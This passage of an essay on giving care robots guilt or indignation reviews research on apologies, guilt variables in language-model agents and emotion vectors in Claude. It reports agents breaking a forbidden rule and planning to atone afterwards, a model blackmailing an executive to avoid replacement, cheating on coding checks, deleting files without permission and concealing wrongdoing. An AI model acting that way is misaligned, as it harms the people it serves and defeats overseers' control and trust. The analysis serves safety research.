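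The partner had a virtual face that reacted to each round. The cooperative version showed joy when both players cooperated and regret when it had exploited the participant. The competitive version did the reverse, so it smiled after exploiting someone. A neutral version showed nothing. Participants cooperated in the following share of rounds:

| Partner's face | Face from another culture | Face from the participant's culture |
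|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| Neutral | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| Competitive | 29.3% | 29.0% |

The program followed the same rule in every condition, so the gap of about 16 points between the cooperative and competitive faces is impressive. But neither face changed cooperation significantly compared with the neutral one. The experiment is good evidence that a machine should not look pleased after exploiting someone, and weaker evidence that looking sorry is better than showing nothing. A later experiment with 711 people did find significantly more cooperation with the cooperative face than with the neutral one.

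When the face came from another culture, people cooperated less with a supposed machine (34.5 percent) than with a supposed human (41.2 percent), but the difference was no longer significant with the cooperative face.

de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, then varied how the partner played. A generous program always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes forgave a defection. An extortionate program cooperated just often enough to make it worth the participant's while, and defected often enough to come out ahead. Among the 321 participants, the cooperative face increased cooperation with the generous program (*r* = 0.23) but had no significant effect with the extortionate one. People also rated the extortionist's emotions as less genuine, at 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.94 for the generous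 program.

The standard test of whether the partner's face mattered more with one program than with the other narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.068), but a more targeted test showed a difference. The partner's play explained roughly nine times as much of the variation in cooperation as its face did.

These experiments can't isolate the effect of regret, because the cooperative face always combined it with joy. The generous program exploited people only if they had defected in the round before, so it probably rarely showed regret. The extortionate program had more occasions to show it, but de Melo and Terada detected no effect. This suggests that a sad face may not make up for a robot repeatedly coming back late.

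### Informing, repairing and manipulating

The care robot's apology to the resident could inform her about its future behaviour, help repair their relationship, or manipulate her. An apology can do more than one of these at once, but showing that it does each one requires different evidence.

People seem to use emotional displays as information. In *Reverse Appraisal*, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale ran three experiments on how people judge from a computer player's face whether it is a cooperator or a competitor. In de Melo and Terada's 2020 experiment, participants also predicted their partner's next move. Once the analysis accounted for these predictions, the face had no significant further effect on cooperation. Participants apparently cooperated more with a regretful partner because they expected it to cooperate.

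If the resident needs only information, the robot can often give it more precisely without showing emotion. For example, saying "I will be back in 25 minutes" is more useful to her than making a sorrowful face.

Repair is different because the robot may owe her an apology even if it tells her nothing new. Suppose an engineer has fixed the scheduling fault and she already knows that the robot will be punctual from now on. The robot still left her on the floor for longer than it should have. *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision making* describes a display of guilt as an apology that signals regret and helps to avoid reprisals.

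Of these experiments, the one with 711 participants in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) comes closest to testing repair. Participants learned before the game that their partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, supposedly based on questionnaires. A partner with a bad reputation had to show cooperative emotions as well as play generously to end up with a good one.

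This suggests that displays can help restore trust when good behaviour accompanies them. But the participants had no grievance of their own, since the experimenters had invented the bad reputation, whereas the resident has been lying on the floor. None of these games involved a physical robot that had failed someone who depended on it, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a robot's apology would repair the resident's trust.

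The same experiment also gives the best reason to worry about manipulation. An extortionate partner that started with a good reputation kept it if its face showed cooperative emotions. De Melo and colleagues call this forgiveness and see it as a way for people to correct errors in judging each other. That makes sense if the partner defected by mistake, but this one was systematically exploiting participants.

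A care home could end up with such a robot even if nobody intended to deceive anyone. Suppose a manufacturer tests several styles of apology and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. The winning style might work because residents can plan around what the robot tells them, or because they feel too sorry for it to complain. The manufacturer could tell these apart by checking whether residents who hear the apology predict the robot's next delay more accurately. If they only become more forgiving, the apology is probably manipulating them. (Whether a display of guilt is deceptive when the machine feels nothing is a further question.)

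### Why cheap guilt loses its value

An apology is informative only if a robot that is going to improve is more likely to give it than one that isn't. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the robot will be more punctual in future. If robots apologise equally well whether or not they will improve, the apology should leave her estimate at 50 percent. If a robot that won't improve could produce a convincing apology only a fifth of the time, hearing one should raise her estimate to

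0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 percent.

If a robot apologises after every delay but keeps being late, its apologies give the person working with it no reason to trust it more. She will presumably learn to ignore them, including any that come with a real improvement.

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) studied how honest apologies can survive among fake ones. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which they sometimes defect by accident. Guilt-prone agents normally cooperate, apologise when they defect by accident, and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers defect, apologise, and defect again.

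Two cooperators earn 2 points each per round, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3. If fake apologies always worked and an agent lost *d* points each time it apologised, a faker would earn 3 − *d* per round from a forgiving partner. Two guilt-prone agents would earn about 2 each, since they rarely need to apologise. Faking would therefore earn less than cooperating only if *d* were more than about 1. Fakers lose more points this way because they have to apologise after every round.

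A smaller loss of points is enough if fake apologies sometimes fail, because a partner who sees through one stops cooperating. In simulations with an average of 20 rounds, guilt was most likely to spread when an apology lost the agent 0.4 points if 95 percent of fakes worked, and 0.2 points if 90 percent did. When fewer than 90 percent worked, deducting points for apologies only made guilt less likely to spread. Guilt was also more likely to spread when fakers lost more points than sincere agents, and when partners interacted for longer.

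People can't read guilt perfectly in each other, but a robot's guilt is much easier to fake, because a designer can program the same voice and posture whatever the robot will do next. By this reasoning, a robot must give something up for its apology to be credible, but it is hard to say what that could be. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* (2025), Rosenstock asks what would count as a verifiable cost for an AI, other than actual money, and says it is "basically free" for a chatbot to say sorry. Subtracting points from a guilt variable inside the care robot doesn't solve this, since the resident can't see the points and losing them doesn't matter to anyone.

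The cost would do more good if it fell on whoever gains when the robot breaks its promises. In the vacuuming case, that is the home, which gets a clean corridor. There are several ways to arrange this:

- The robot could make its restrictions visible. If guilt bars it from optional jobs while the resident is waiting, it could tell her so before it turns down the next corridor. The home loses some cleaning, and the robot is less likely to be late. This would help her even if she didn't regard it as a sign of guilt.
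- The home could compensate her, for example with a partial refund or an extra visit at a time she chooses. This makes broken promises more expensive for the home. The extra visit should come out of the robot's vacuuming time, not out of her neighbour's visits.
- The robot could keep a record of when it promised to return and when it did. The record costs little, but it is hard to fake if neither the robot nor the home can edit it.

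A restriction is credible only if it stays in place. If staff can quietly lift it as soon as the resident falls asleep, it becomes another display of guilt with little consequence for the robot. Some residents also won't remember whether the robot kept its last promise, so their families or an inspector should be able to check the record for them.

A bigger sacrifice doesn't always make a robot's apology better. If the robot gave up useful work after every two-minute delay, residents would get less help, and they might have believed its apologies anyway. For a small delay, it would be enough to apologise briefly and be on time for the next visit.

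### From simulated populations to one home

Whether a kind of guilt spreads or dies out in a simulation doesn't show whether it would be good for the residents of a care home. In the model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, guilt survives if agents with it score well enough for others to copy them. The care robot's designer decides whether it has guilt, so the robot doesn't have to outcompete anyone. Rosenstock also warns in Science News that such simulations contain many assumptions, so a single study can't support strong conclusions.

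The agents in that model also start by defecting deliberately, and they never make mistakes. The care robot that misjudged how long a corridor would take is more like the agents in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, which defect by accident and need a way to recover. Rosenstock and O'Connor's model also fits the home because the robot may make the same resident hundreds of promises. She therefore has many chances to learn whether its apologies mean anything, and the home has more to lose if she stops believing them.

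Social guilt transfers badly to robots. It protects an agent from partners that would exploit its remorse, but a robot with social guilt would owe the resident an apology only if she would feel guilty towards the robot, and many people feel very little guilt of this kind. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), people who had exploited a cooperative AI partner for their own gain rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. A robot that apologised only to partners who feel guilt would therefore apologise less often to Americans. The robot also has little need for the protection, because the resident gains nothing by "defecting" against it when it comes back late.

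Checking whether a complaint is true already protects a robot from people who complain to get more of its time, so it doesn't need to measure their remorse. If the robot withheld guilt from anyone who shows none, it would also punish residents who are confused or don't think they can wrong a robot.

Selection could operate again through purchasing, because care homes choose which robots to buy and manufacturers copy the designs that sell. If buyers judge robots by how residents feel after an apology, the designs with the most touching apologies may spread. A robot with a plain voice and a good record has a better chance if buyers instead compare when it promised to return with when it did.

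## Guilt and other emotions in agents run by language models

The robots in the earlier sections have only the emotions that their designers programmed. A designer can now leave much of a robot's planning to a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The designer can still give such a robot a guilt variable and describe its value to the model in words. But the model has also learned from many descriptions of guilty, angry and desperate people, and it may act somewhat like them even if nobody wanted it to.

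### Guilt in a survival game

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested the first possibility in a game called DECIDE-SIM. Four agents, all run by the same language model, try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and needs 12.5 units to reach the end. It can draw power from a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The instructions forbid using the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes, and drawing power from it harms people. Agents can also send messages, invite each other to meet, and give power to another agent if both are at the discussion table.

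In the scarcest version, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. If every agent takes 2.5 units from the battery, they all survive and nobody gets hurt. In the other two versions, the agents start with 15 or 30 units and don't need any more.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran the game 570 times with 11 models, and the models behaved very differently. When power was scarce, agents run by Claude 3.5 Haiku tapped the grid only 0.1 times per game on average, and 45 percent of them survived. Agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it 36 times, and all of them survived. Gemini's agents still tapped it about 25 times when they started with 30 units each, so the need to survive can't explain most of their tapping. Hardly any agents gave power away.

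All 11 models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current ones would behave. The experiment is still useful as a direct test of how a guilt variable affects an agent run by a language model.

### How the guilt reached the model

Mohammadi and Yavari gave the variable to two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. They call guilt "cortisol" and satisfaction "endorphin", but both are ordinary numbers between 0 and 10. An agent's guilt changes each turn as follows:

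new guilt = max(0, old guilt − 1) + 10 if the agent tapped the grid,

with any excess over 10 cut off. Satisfaction also fades by 1 point a turn. It rises by 8 when the agent gives or receives power, and by 5 for each turn at the discussion table.

The program, not the model, computes with these numbers. When guilt is above a threshold, the program adds a line to the description of the agent's situation. The line includes the words "I feel a strong sense of guilt" and mentions an impulse to rectify the mistake. It stays for about three turns after a violation. When satisfaction is high, the program adds a similar line about satisfaction and connection to the group.

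This is cruder than the guilt in the worked example of the late return. A single violation takes guilt to its maximum, so a fifth in a row adds nothing. An agent about to run out of power gets the same guilt as one that is hoarding it. Guilt falls only with time, even if the agent makes amends. Mohammadi and Yavari write that the agents discovered apologies and gifts of power without explicit instruction, but this overstates the finding, because the added line says that the agent wants to put things right.

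### Fewer violations and more talk

These are the averages over ten games in the scarcest version, counting all four agents together:

| What the agents had | Gemini: violations | Gemini: gifts of power | Qwen: violations | Qwen: gifts of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 36.0 | 0 | 31.3 | 0 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 0 | 20.3 | 0 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
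| Both, with a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Advance notice of guilt in the instructions | 8.5 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 1.9 |

The guilt line had a large effect, and satisfaction added little here. Mohammadi and Yavari report that violations fell by up to 54 percent, but that figure is in percentage points. Gemini's agents tapped the grid in 69 percent of their turns without emotion and in 15 percent with it, which is about 77 percent fewer violations.

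The reported rise in cooperation of more than 1,000 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of it is in messages and invitations. It comes from a score that, for Gemini, rose from 0.2 to 10.94. The second figure matches 10.9 messages and invitations per game plus 0.04 gifts of power per turn. Gifts of power did rise, from none to 2.3 per game.

Talking may also have reduced violations simply by using up turns. An agent takes one action per turn, so it can't tap the grid while apologising.

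Like the guilt in Arkin's adaptor, this guilt can't prevent a first violation. With the memory, Qwen's agents tapped the grid 3.9 times per game on average, with very little variation between games, as one would expect if each of the four agents tapped it once and then stopped. A single tap gives an agent more than enough power for the rest of the game, so the guilt came when the agent no longer had much reason to offend again. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether guilt would restrain an agent that still stood to gain from another violation.

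The agents also made amends to the wrong recipients. The hospitals lost the power, but the game has no action for returning it to them. In one log, an agent that feels guilty about the grid tries to compensate by sending power to another agent, which is standing at the grid's access point. This is like the care robot making up for the resident's fall by helping another robot recharge.

### Agents that planned to atone

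In a separate condition, Mohammadi and Yavari left out the variables and wrote the emotions into the instructions, which said that an agent feels strong guilt when it taps the grid and has an impulse to rectify its mistake. Some agents used this information to plan ahead. On turn 4, one of Gemini's agents decided to tap the grid despite the guilt, then go to the discussion table and give power away to feel better. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality". An agent that anticipates guilt could likewise plan to break a norm and relieve the guilt afterwards.

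They conclude that telling agents about guilt in advance is far less effective than adding guilt after a violation. Their example is Qwen under scarcity, which had 20.8 violations with advance notice and 6.9 with guilt added afterward. But this is the only one of the six combinations of model and starting power in which the difference is large. Gemini under scarcity had nearly the same number of violations either way, and when power was plentiful, the agents with advance notice committed fewer violations (2.7 against 4.8 for Gemini, 1.8 against 3.6 for Qwen). The agents with advance notice also made more gifts of power in all six combinations than the agents that had the variables without memory. When power was plentiful, for example, Qwen's agents made 19.4 gifts per game with advance notice and 1.0 with the variables.

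Planning to atone looks bad in the logs but didn't usually lead to more harm. Although guilt comes only after the offence, this may not prevent such planning for long, because an agent that has offended once has read the line about guilt and can expect to read it again. Mohammadi and Yavari found no planned atonement among the agents with the variables, but those agents had only 13 turns to learn, whereas a care robot would have months.

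### The missing neutral warning

The guilt line appears just after a violation, reminds the agent that it did something wrong, names an emotion, and suggests repair. Any of these could explain the fall in violations. Mohammadi and Yavari didn't test a neutral line, such as "You tapped the forbidden grid last turn, which harmed people. Consider how to make up for it."

If a neutral line worked as well as the original, the guilt variable would only set how long a reminder is displayed. The memory results make this fairly plausible. The memory, which records the turn, the act and the level of guilt, cut violations further in all six combinations, but the record of the act might have been enough without the guilt. A good experiment would compare four lines after each violation: a bare record, a record with a suggestion to make amends, a statement of guilt with no suggestion, and the original.

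A designer could run this experiment cheaply on current models. All 570 games together cost less than 30 dollars.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The guilt line in DECIDE-SIM comes from outside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the most capable. They used 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

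To get a vector for guilt, they averaged the activations over all the stories about guilt and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

guilt vector = average for guilt stories − average for all stories.

They also removed patterns that vary in emotionally neutral text, since these probably have nothing to do with emotion. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity. The more the activity points that way, the more strongly the emotion concept is present.

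The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the dose of Tylenol a user mentions taking is raised to a dangerous level, activity along the "afraid" vector rises and activity along the "calm" vector falls, though only a number in the message has changed. The "guilty" vector is active when a user admits to being at a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday. It also makes the model more likely to produce the words "conscience", "blamed" and "shame", so it may not separate guilt from shame very well.

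One example looks a lot like indignation. A user asks for help getting young, lower-income people with "high-spending behavior" to use a product more, and the "angry" vector is active throughout the model's reasoning as it recognises that the request is harmful. The example shows only that anger and a moral judgement occurred together. The model might have objected just as firmly without the anger.

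### Blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

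An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22 percent of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reports that steering the model towards desperation raised the rate to as high as 72 percent, while steering it towards calm lowered it to as low as zero. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. A designer therefore can't assume that strengthening an emotion vector will make a robot steadily firmer. Even if a little anger made the care robot refuse the visitor more clearly, a lot might make it announce his crime to everyone in the dining room.

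Another test gave the model programming tasks that it could complete only by exploiting a flaw in the checks. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had worked. Steering the model toward desperation made it cheat more, and steering it toward calm made it cheat less. Reducing calm also filled its text with capital letters and outbursts. Increasing desperation raised cheating by as much as reducing calm did, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A calm tone is therefore poor evidence that nothing like desperation is affecting what a model does.

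### Tracking the passage

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage or the words about to follow, rather than a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors track her grief, and they may go back to representing Claude's own reaction when the story ends. In a conversation, their activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better (*r* = 0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59).

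Emotion from earlier in a text can still affect the model, because the model can draw on its processing of that text. In one test, a user says that their marriage has lately been either "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The "happy" vector is more active before the reply when the user has said the marriage is good. This access to earlier processing can serve as a memory of emotion, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no continuously active state that would correspond to being in a mood.

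A later experiment shows that these traces can affect choices even when they don't show in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7. They then ran the text through the model again, steering the model towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose which zone to continue in. Five of the seven models tended to prefer a zone with a positive trace and avoid one with a negative trace, though the text was identical in every condition.

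The trace seems to mark the zone as good or bad for anybody rather than record how the model itself felt, even though it looks like a feeling about a place that outlasts its cause. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and it also changed the model's predictions about what a third person would choose.

A robot's statement that it feels fine, or guilty, is weak evidence of whether it does. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a second model could recognise sadness or fear in a steered model's answers even when the steered model didn't report the emotion.

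### When relaxation does damage

Keeping models calm, the simple policy that the blackmail results suggest, can also make them more destructive. Anthropic reported this for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the model's system card, a report on testing before release. The experimenters took coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and let it continue again from just before that point. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it stop and think, and do less damage.

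Perhaps calm helps when the danger comes from panic and hurts when it comes from haste. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes instead that the model represents situations, such as being an agent that is running out of options. The emotion vectors would pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. When the model finds a way to cheat, desperation would then fall because the model now has an option, without any emotion being relieved. Steering towards "perfectionist", a character trait, reduced damage in much the same way as steering towards paranoia, which also fits this view.

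Some of Peiris's evidence is weaker. Peiris argues that real desperation should produce visibly desperate text, but a person who is desperate for money can still fill in a false tax return neatly. Peiris also finds it anomalous that vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. But human satisfaction depends on what a person thinks they have achieved, so people can be satisfied with a proof that is wrong.

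Peiris proposes a good test, though, which is to measure the emotion vectors in two episodes where the model concealed something it had done wrong. Anthropic's report on these episodes covers internal features for concealment and manipulation but not the emotion vectors. The result would matter to a designer whichever theory is right, because if the vectors stayed flat during the concealment, a monitor that checked only for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

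### Other models, and guilt in particular

Similar structure exists in other companies' models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the story method on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B not yet trained as an assistant. The main dimension of its emotion vectors matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (*r* = 0.72, against 0.81 for Claude). van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The match for emotional intensity or excitement was less reliable. It varied with which model had written the stories, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

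These findings concern how emotion concepts relate to one another, and neither project tested whether the concepts affect behaviour. Hollowell also found some of the same structure in the model's starting representations of single words, before it has processed any context. A model could presumably represent the relations between emotions well without using them.

Steering experiments are more informative:

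- *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion representations affect behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.
- *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a blackmail test on Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs. A direction running from calm to desperate turned the rate up or down, whereas the direction that best revealed the model's decision was not a useful control.
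- In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Some apparent effects of strong anger may therefore come from a model that has stopped working properly.

There is less evidence about guilt itself. Anthropic's system card describes a coding task in which Claude Mythos Preview had to delete some files. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting them. It emptied them instead, even though an internal feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this plan. Anthropic worries that training on such an episode could teach a model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones. Rewarding a robot for finishing its tasks could weaken the link between guilt and restraint in the same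 way.

The system card also mentions a "guilt/refusal circuit". When the experimenters strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often refused to continue, though moderate amplification made it misbehave more in some other settings. Anthropic suggests that a strong enough sense of wrongdoing overrides the action. This resembles guilt acting as a veto, but the evidence doesn't support calling it guilt. The emotion vectors closest to this feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", and even those were only slightly similar.

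Mentioning guilt in the description of an act can also change how a model judges it. According to *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding remorse to a moral case made models rate the act as considerably more acceptable, while adding anger or disgust made them rate it as less acceptable. The models probably learned this from people, who often treat remorse as a reason to forgive. It would be a problem for a robot that judges its own conduct, since a line about how guilty it feels might lead the model to rate coming back late as more acceptable.

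Robots also need to interpret what they see. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) steered models that process both images and text. In one test on photographs of faces, steering changed the emotion the model named in 47 percent of images. In another, steering towards disgust made the model answer "disgust" for only 32 of 3,500 images. Both tests measured a model's answers about pictures, so they don't show how a robot would treat the person in front of it.

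### The care robot without an emotion module

Suppose the designer of the care robot decides not to give it guilt or indignation, and uses a language model to plan its rounds. One night the home is short of staff, and the robot has to visit 12 residents in an hour but can reach only eight. This is much like a programming task with impossible requirements. If the model responds as Claude did to such a task, something like desperation could build up with each missed visit and make the model more likely to record visits that never took place, possibly with no sign of desperation in the log.

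The designer can deal with this without deciding whether the robot has emotions. The robot should be able to report, without penalty, that it can't finish the round. The home can compare the log with the sensors on residents' doors. If the designer can measure the model's internal activity, a rise in desperation could prompt someone to check, but a flat reading shouldn't reassure anyone. Training the robot to sound calm would be a mistake. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that teaching a model to suppress emotional expression may only teach it to hide what is going on inside.

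The designer should also test the robot for the specific failures that could happen in the home. Steering it towards calm might make it less likely to falsify the log but more likely to throw away a resident's papers without asking. Anger can have opposite effects at different strengths, so a test at one strength is a poor guide to the robot's behaviour at another. For acts such as handing over a purse, a separate program should check permission before the robot moves, whatever state the model is in.

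Leaving emotion out also doesn't give the robot the useful part of guilt. The hidden traces that Berg and Kaiser found exist only in the stored processing of one conversation. If the robot starts a new conversation every morning, the model has no trace of having left a woman on the floor the night before. A lasting response to the broken promise needs a record outside the model, and the program has to include that record in the model's input when the robot next makes her a promise.

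The designer then has to choose between writing "I feel guilty about last night" and "Last night the robot returned 15 minutes late and she had fallen". Mohammadi and Yavari left out a comparison with a neutral warning, which would help the designer decide. With an open model, a researcher could also check whether the guilty wording activates the "guilty" vector, then suppress that vector and see whether the robot still apologises. If it does, the apology doesn't depend on that representation of guilt. Until somebody has done this, the designer should probably use the second wording, which at least describes what happened.

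## Should a robot have guilt or indignation at all?

A designer who wants a guilty robot could mean any of three things. The first is an internal variable that changes what the robot does after it breaks a promise. The second is a display, such as a lowered head and an apologetic voice, that changes what people think of the robot. The third is a felt experience of guilt, which nobody knows how to build on purpose or how to check for in a machine. A robot can have the variable or the display alone. People often argue about "robot emotion" without saying which they mean, and several of their arguments work for one design but fail for another.

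### Whether a moral robot needs emotion

Some philosophers suspect that a robot without emotion can't be moral at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent has to handle situations that no rule anticipated, and it has to care how they turn out.
2. Only emotion makes this possible.
3. Robots have no emotions, because they lack consciousness and feelings.
4. A robot can therefore only follow rules, and an agent that follows rules without caring is dangerous in the way a psychopath is.

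Psychopathic offenders are a poor comparison for robots, since many are also impulsive and indifferent to punishment, and a robot need not be. A bigger problem is that the argument uses "emotion" in two senses. Robots probably lack felt emotion, but the evidence that emotion helps people act on norms concerns what emotion does, and a functional emotion might do the same. If the argument is strictly about felt states, it implies that nobody should trust a robot with a moral decision, and it gives a designer no reason to add a guilt variable.

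Rejecting the argument doesn't mean that fixed rules are enough. Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* describes a care robot whose patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot has to consult a remote supervisor before giving anyone medicine, but the connection is down, and it knows the medicine would do no harm. Scheutz thinks a human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether she could later justify breaking the rule, and that empathy would probably influence her too.

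The robot doesn't seem to need empathy for any of these steps, though. It could detect the pain, give it a lot of weight, know what the rule is for, and later explain why it broke the rule, all without feeling anything. A robot with strong empathy and poor judgement might also give the medicine to a patient for whom it was unsafe. Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, calls affect "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ethical decisions. An agent can reach them by reasoning alone, and some emotional reactions are bad. This fits Malle and Scheutz's view that moral competence consists mainly of norms, judgement, action and communication.

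In *Towards more humane machines*, Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018) are keener on empathy. They want robots to have a human-like urge to look after people, and add that a robot's empathy could be better than ours because it needn't favour those who are nearby or belong to the same group. But empathy without those biases is a steady concern for everyone's welfare, which a robot could have as an ordinary goal. That concern would be an excellent thing to build into a robot, though it isn't obviously an emotion.

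### Whether looking guilty is enough

People can't inspect each other's feelings. Someone whose friend apologises for missing her birthday can judge his guilt only by his words, his face and his later behaviour. If that is enough between friends, it seems unfair to demand more of a robot. The care robot would then need only to look guilty, and its designer could ignore what was happening inside it.

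This is an argument for displaying remorse. The obvious objection is that the display would deceive people, since a robot's remorse is much easier to fake than a friend's.

The experiments in Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, show how little it takes to change what people believe. A small Nao robot talks about a runaway train at a coal mine. It could have diverted the train and killed one miner, but it did nothing and four miners died. In one version it reports this flatly. In the other it says that it feels guilty and ashamed, looks down, and lights its eyes blue. People then rated the robot's mind on a scale from 1 to 7:

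| Experiment | Participants | Ability to feel: flat robot | Ability to feel: guilty robot | Ability to think and plan: flat robot | Ability to think and plan: guilty robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, United States | 108 | 2.72 | 4.06 | 3.95 | 5.08 |
| Online, Dutch | 106 | 2.06 | 3.68 | 3.87 | 5.04 |
| Laboratory, Dutch | 106 | 2.20 | 3.79 | 3.80 | 5.02 |

The two versions differed only in their script and gestures. People still thought the guilty robot could feel more and was better at thinking and planning. In a care home, the mistake about planning might be more dangerous, because a resident who overrates the robot's abilities may rely on it when she should call a nurse.

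Whether a display of guilt deceives the resident depends on what she concludes from it. She might think that the robot feels bad, that it has registered its mistake, or that it will be more careful. If a guilt variable controls the display and also makes the robot more careful, only the first conclusion could be wrong. All three are wrong if the robot produces the display without registering the mistake or becoming more careful.

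The home could find out how much her mistaken belief matters by telling residents that the robot feels nothing. If its apologies still help them, that benefit doesn't depend on deception. The robot can also avoid the problem by saying "I should have come back sooner, and I've told the nurse", which makes no claim about feelings and keeps most of what is useful in an apology.

A display of indignation could deceive the visitor who wants the purse, who might back off because he thinks he has upset the robot. Many people would forgive deceiving a thief, but the robot will sometimes deceive a son on an errand in the same way. It can refuse either of them and give a moral reason without pretending to be angry.

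### Scheutz's affect dilemma

Leaving out the display can hurt people too. Scheutz imagines a robot helping an elderly woman out of bed while she is visibly in pain. It can lift her perfectly well without showing empathy, but if it doesn't react, she may think that it doesn't care. Scheutz argues that every design can do harm:

| Design | Harm if people misread the robot or it reacts wrongly | Harm if its reactions seem right |
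|---|---|---|
| No affect | The woman takes its blankness for indifference | Does not arise, because it shows no reactions |
| Display only | Its mistimed reactions upset her | She becomes attached to a machine that feels nothing, and it could exploit her attachment |
| Felt affect | Both of them suffer from the misunderstanding | The robot can suffer as people do |

Scheutz calls this the affect dilemma and concludes that felt affect is the lesser evil, mainly because people form one-sided attachments to robots. People can become attached even to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, so removing displays of affect wouldn't prevent these attachments. If robots could suffer from unrequited love, the attachment could at least be mutual, and Scheutz expects this to prevent most of the abusive relationships that might otherwise develop between people and unfeeling machines.

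This requires a lot of the robot, and it might not help the woman. People who love each other still exploit each other. The manufacturer would still control the robot and could use her attachment to sell her a more expensive contract. She might also feel obliged to keep the robot company if it suffered whenever she ignored it.

Some evidence suggests that displays of emotion bring people closer to robots, at least at first. Paiva and colleagues describe studies of a robot tutor that taught children about sustainability. After a short session, children saw an empathic robot as a friend and one without empathy as a tutor. But after two months with the empathic robot, most children called it a classmate. Perhaps people come to see a robot in terms of its job over time. These labels don't measure attachment, though, and a child with many friends in class is in a very different position from a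 widow whose most frequent visitor is a robot.

Scheutz may also exaggerate the harm done by a robot that shows no emotion. If the robot stops lifting when the woman winces, asks where it hurts and tells the nurse, she has good reason to think it is looking after her, regardless of its facial expression.

The affect dilemma is about displays of emotion and felt states, so it isn't an objection to an internal variable that nobody sees. Such a variable can make the robot more punctual without encouraging anyone to become attached to it.

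### Whether rules and costs make guilt redundant

A sceptic can object that even the hidden variable is unnecessary. The designer could list everything guilt would make the robot do, then write a rule, penalty or record to produce each behaviour. Staff could read these and see exactly why the robot acted as it did. The complaint that Arkin's adaptor is just a damage counter is a special case of this objection.

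One reply is that such lists never cover everything. Scheutz starts with a robot that has a rule to perform some action in a situation where the action is wrong. The designer forbids the action, so the robot does nothing. Doing nothing may also be wrong, so the designer forbids that too and tells the robot to choose the best permitted action. But sometimes every option is forbidden. If the robot then picks the most useful option, it may pick the morally worst one. Moral penalties don't completely fix this either. A robot that adds them to its other penalties, such as the one for using energy, might call for help and wait beside a badly injured man because carrying him straight to hospital would use too much energy.

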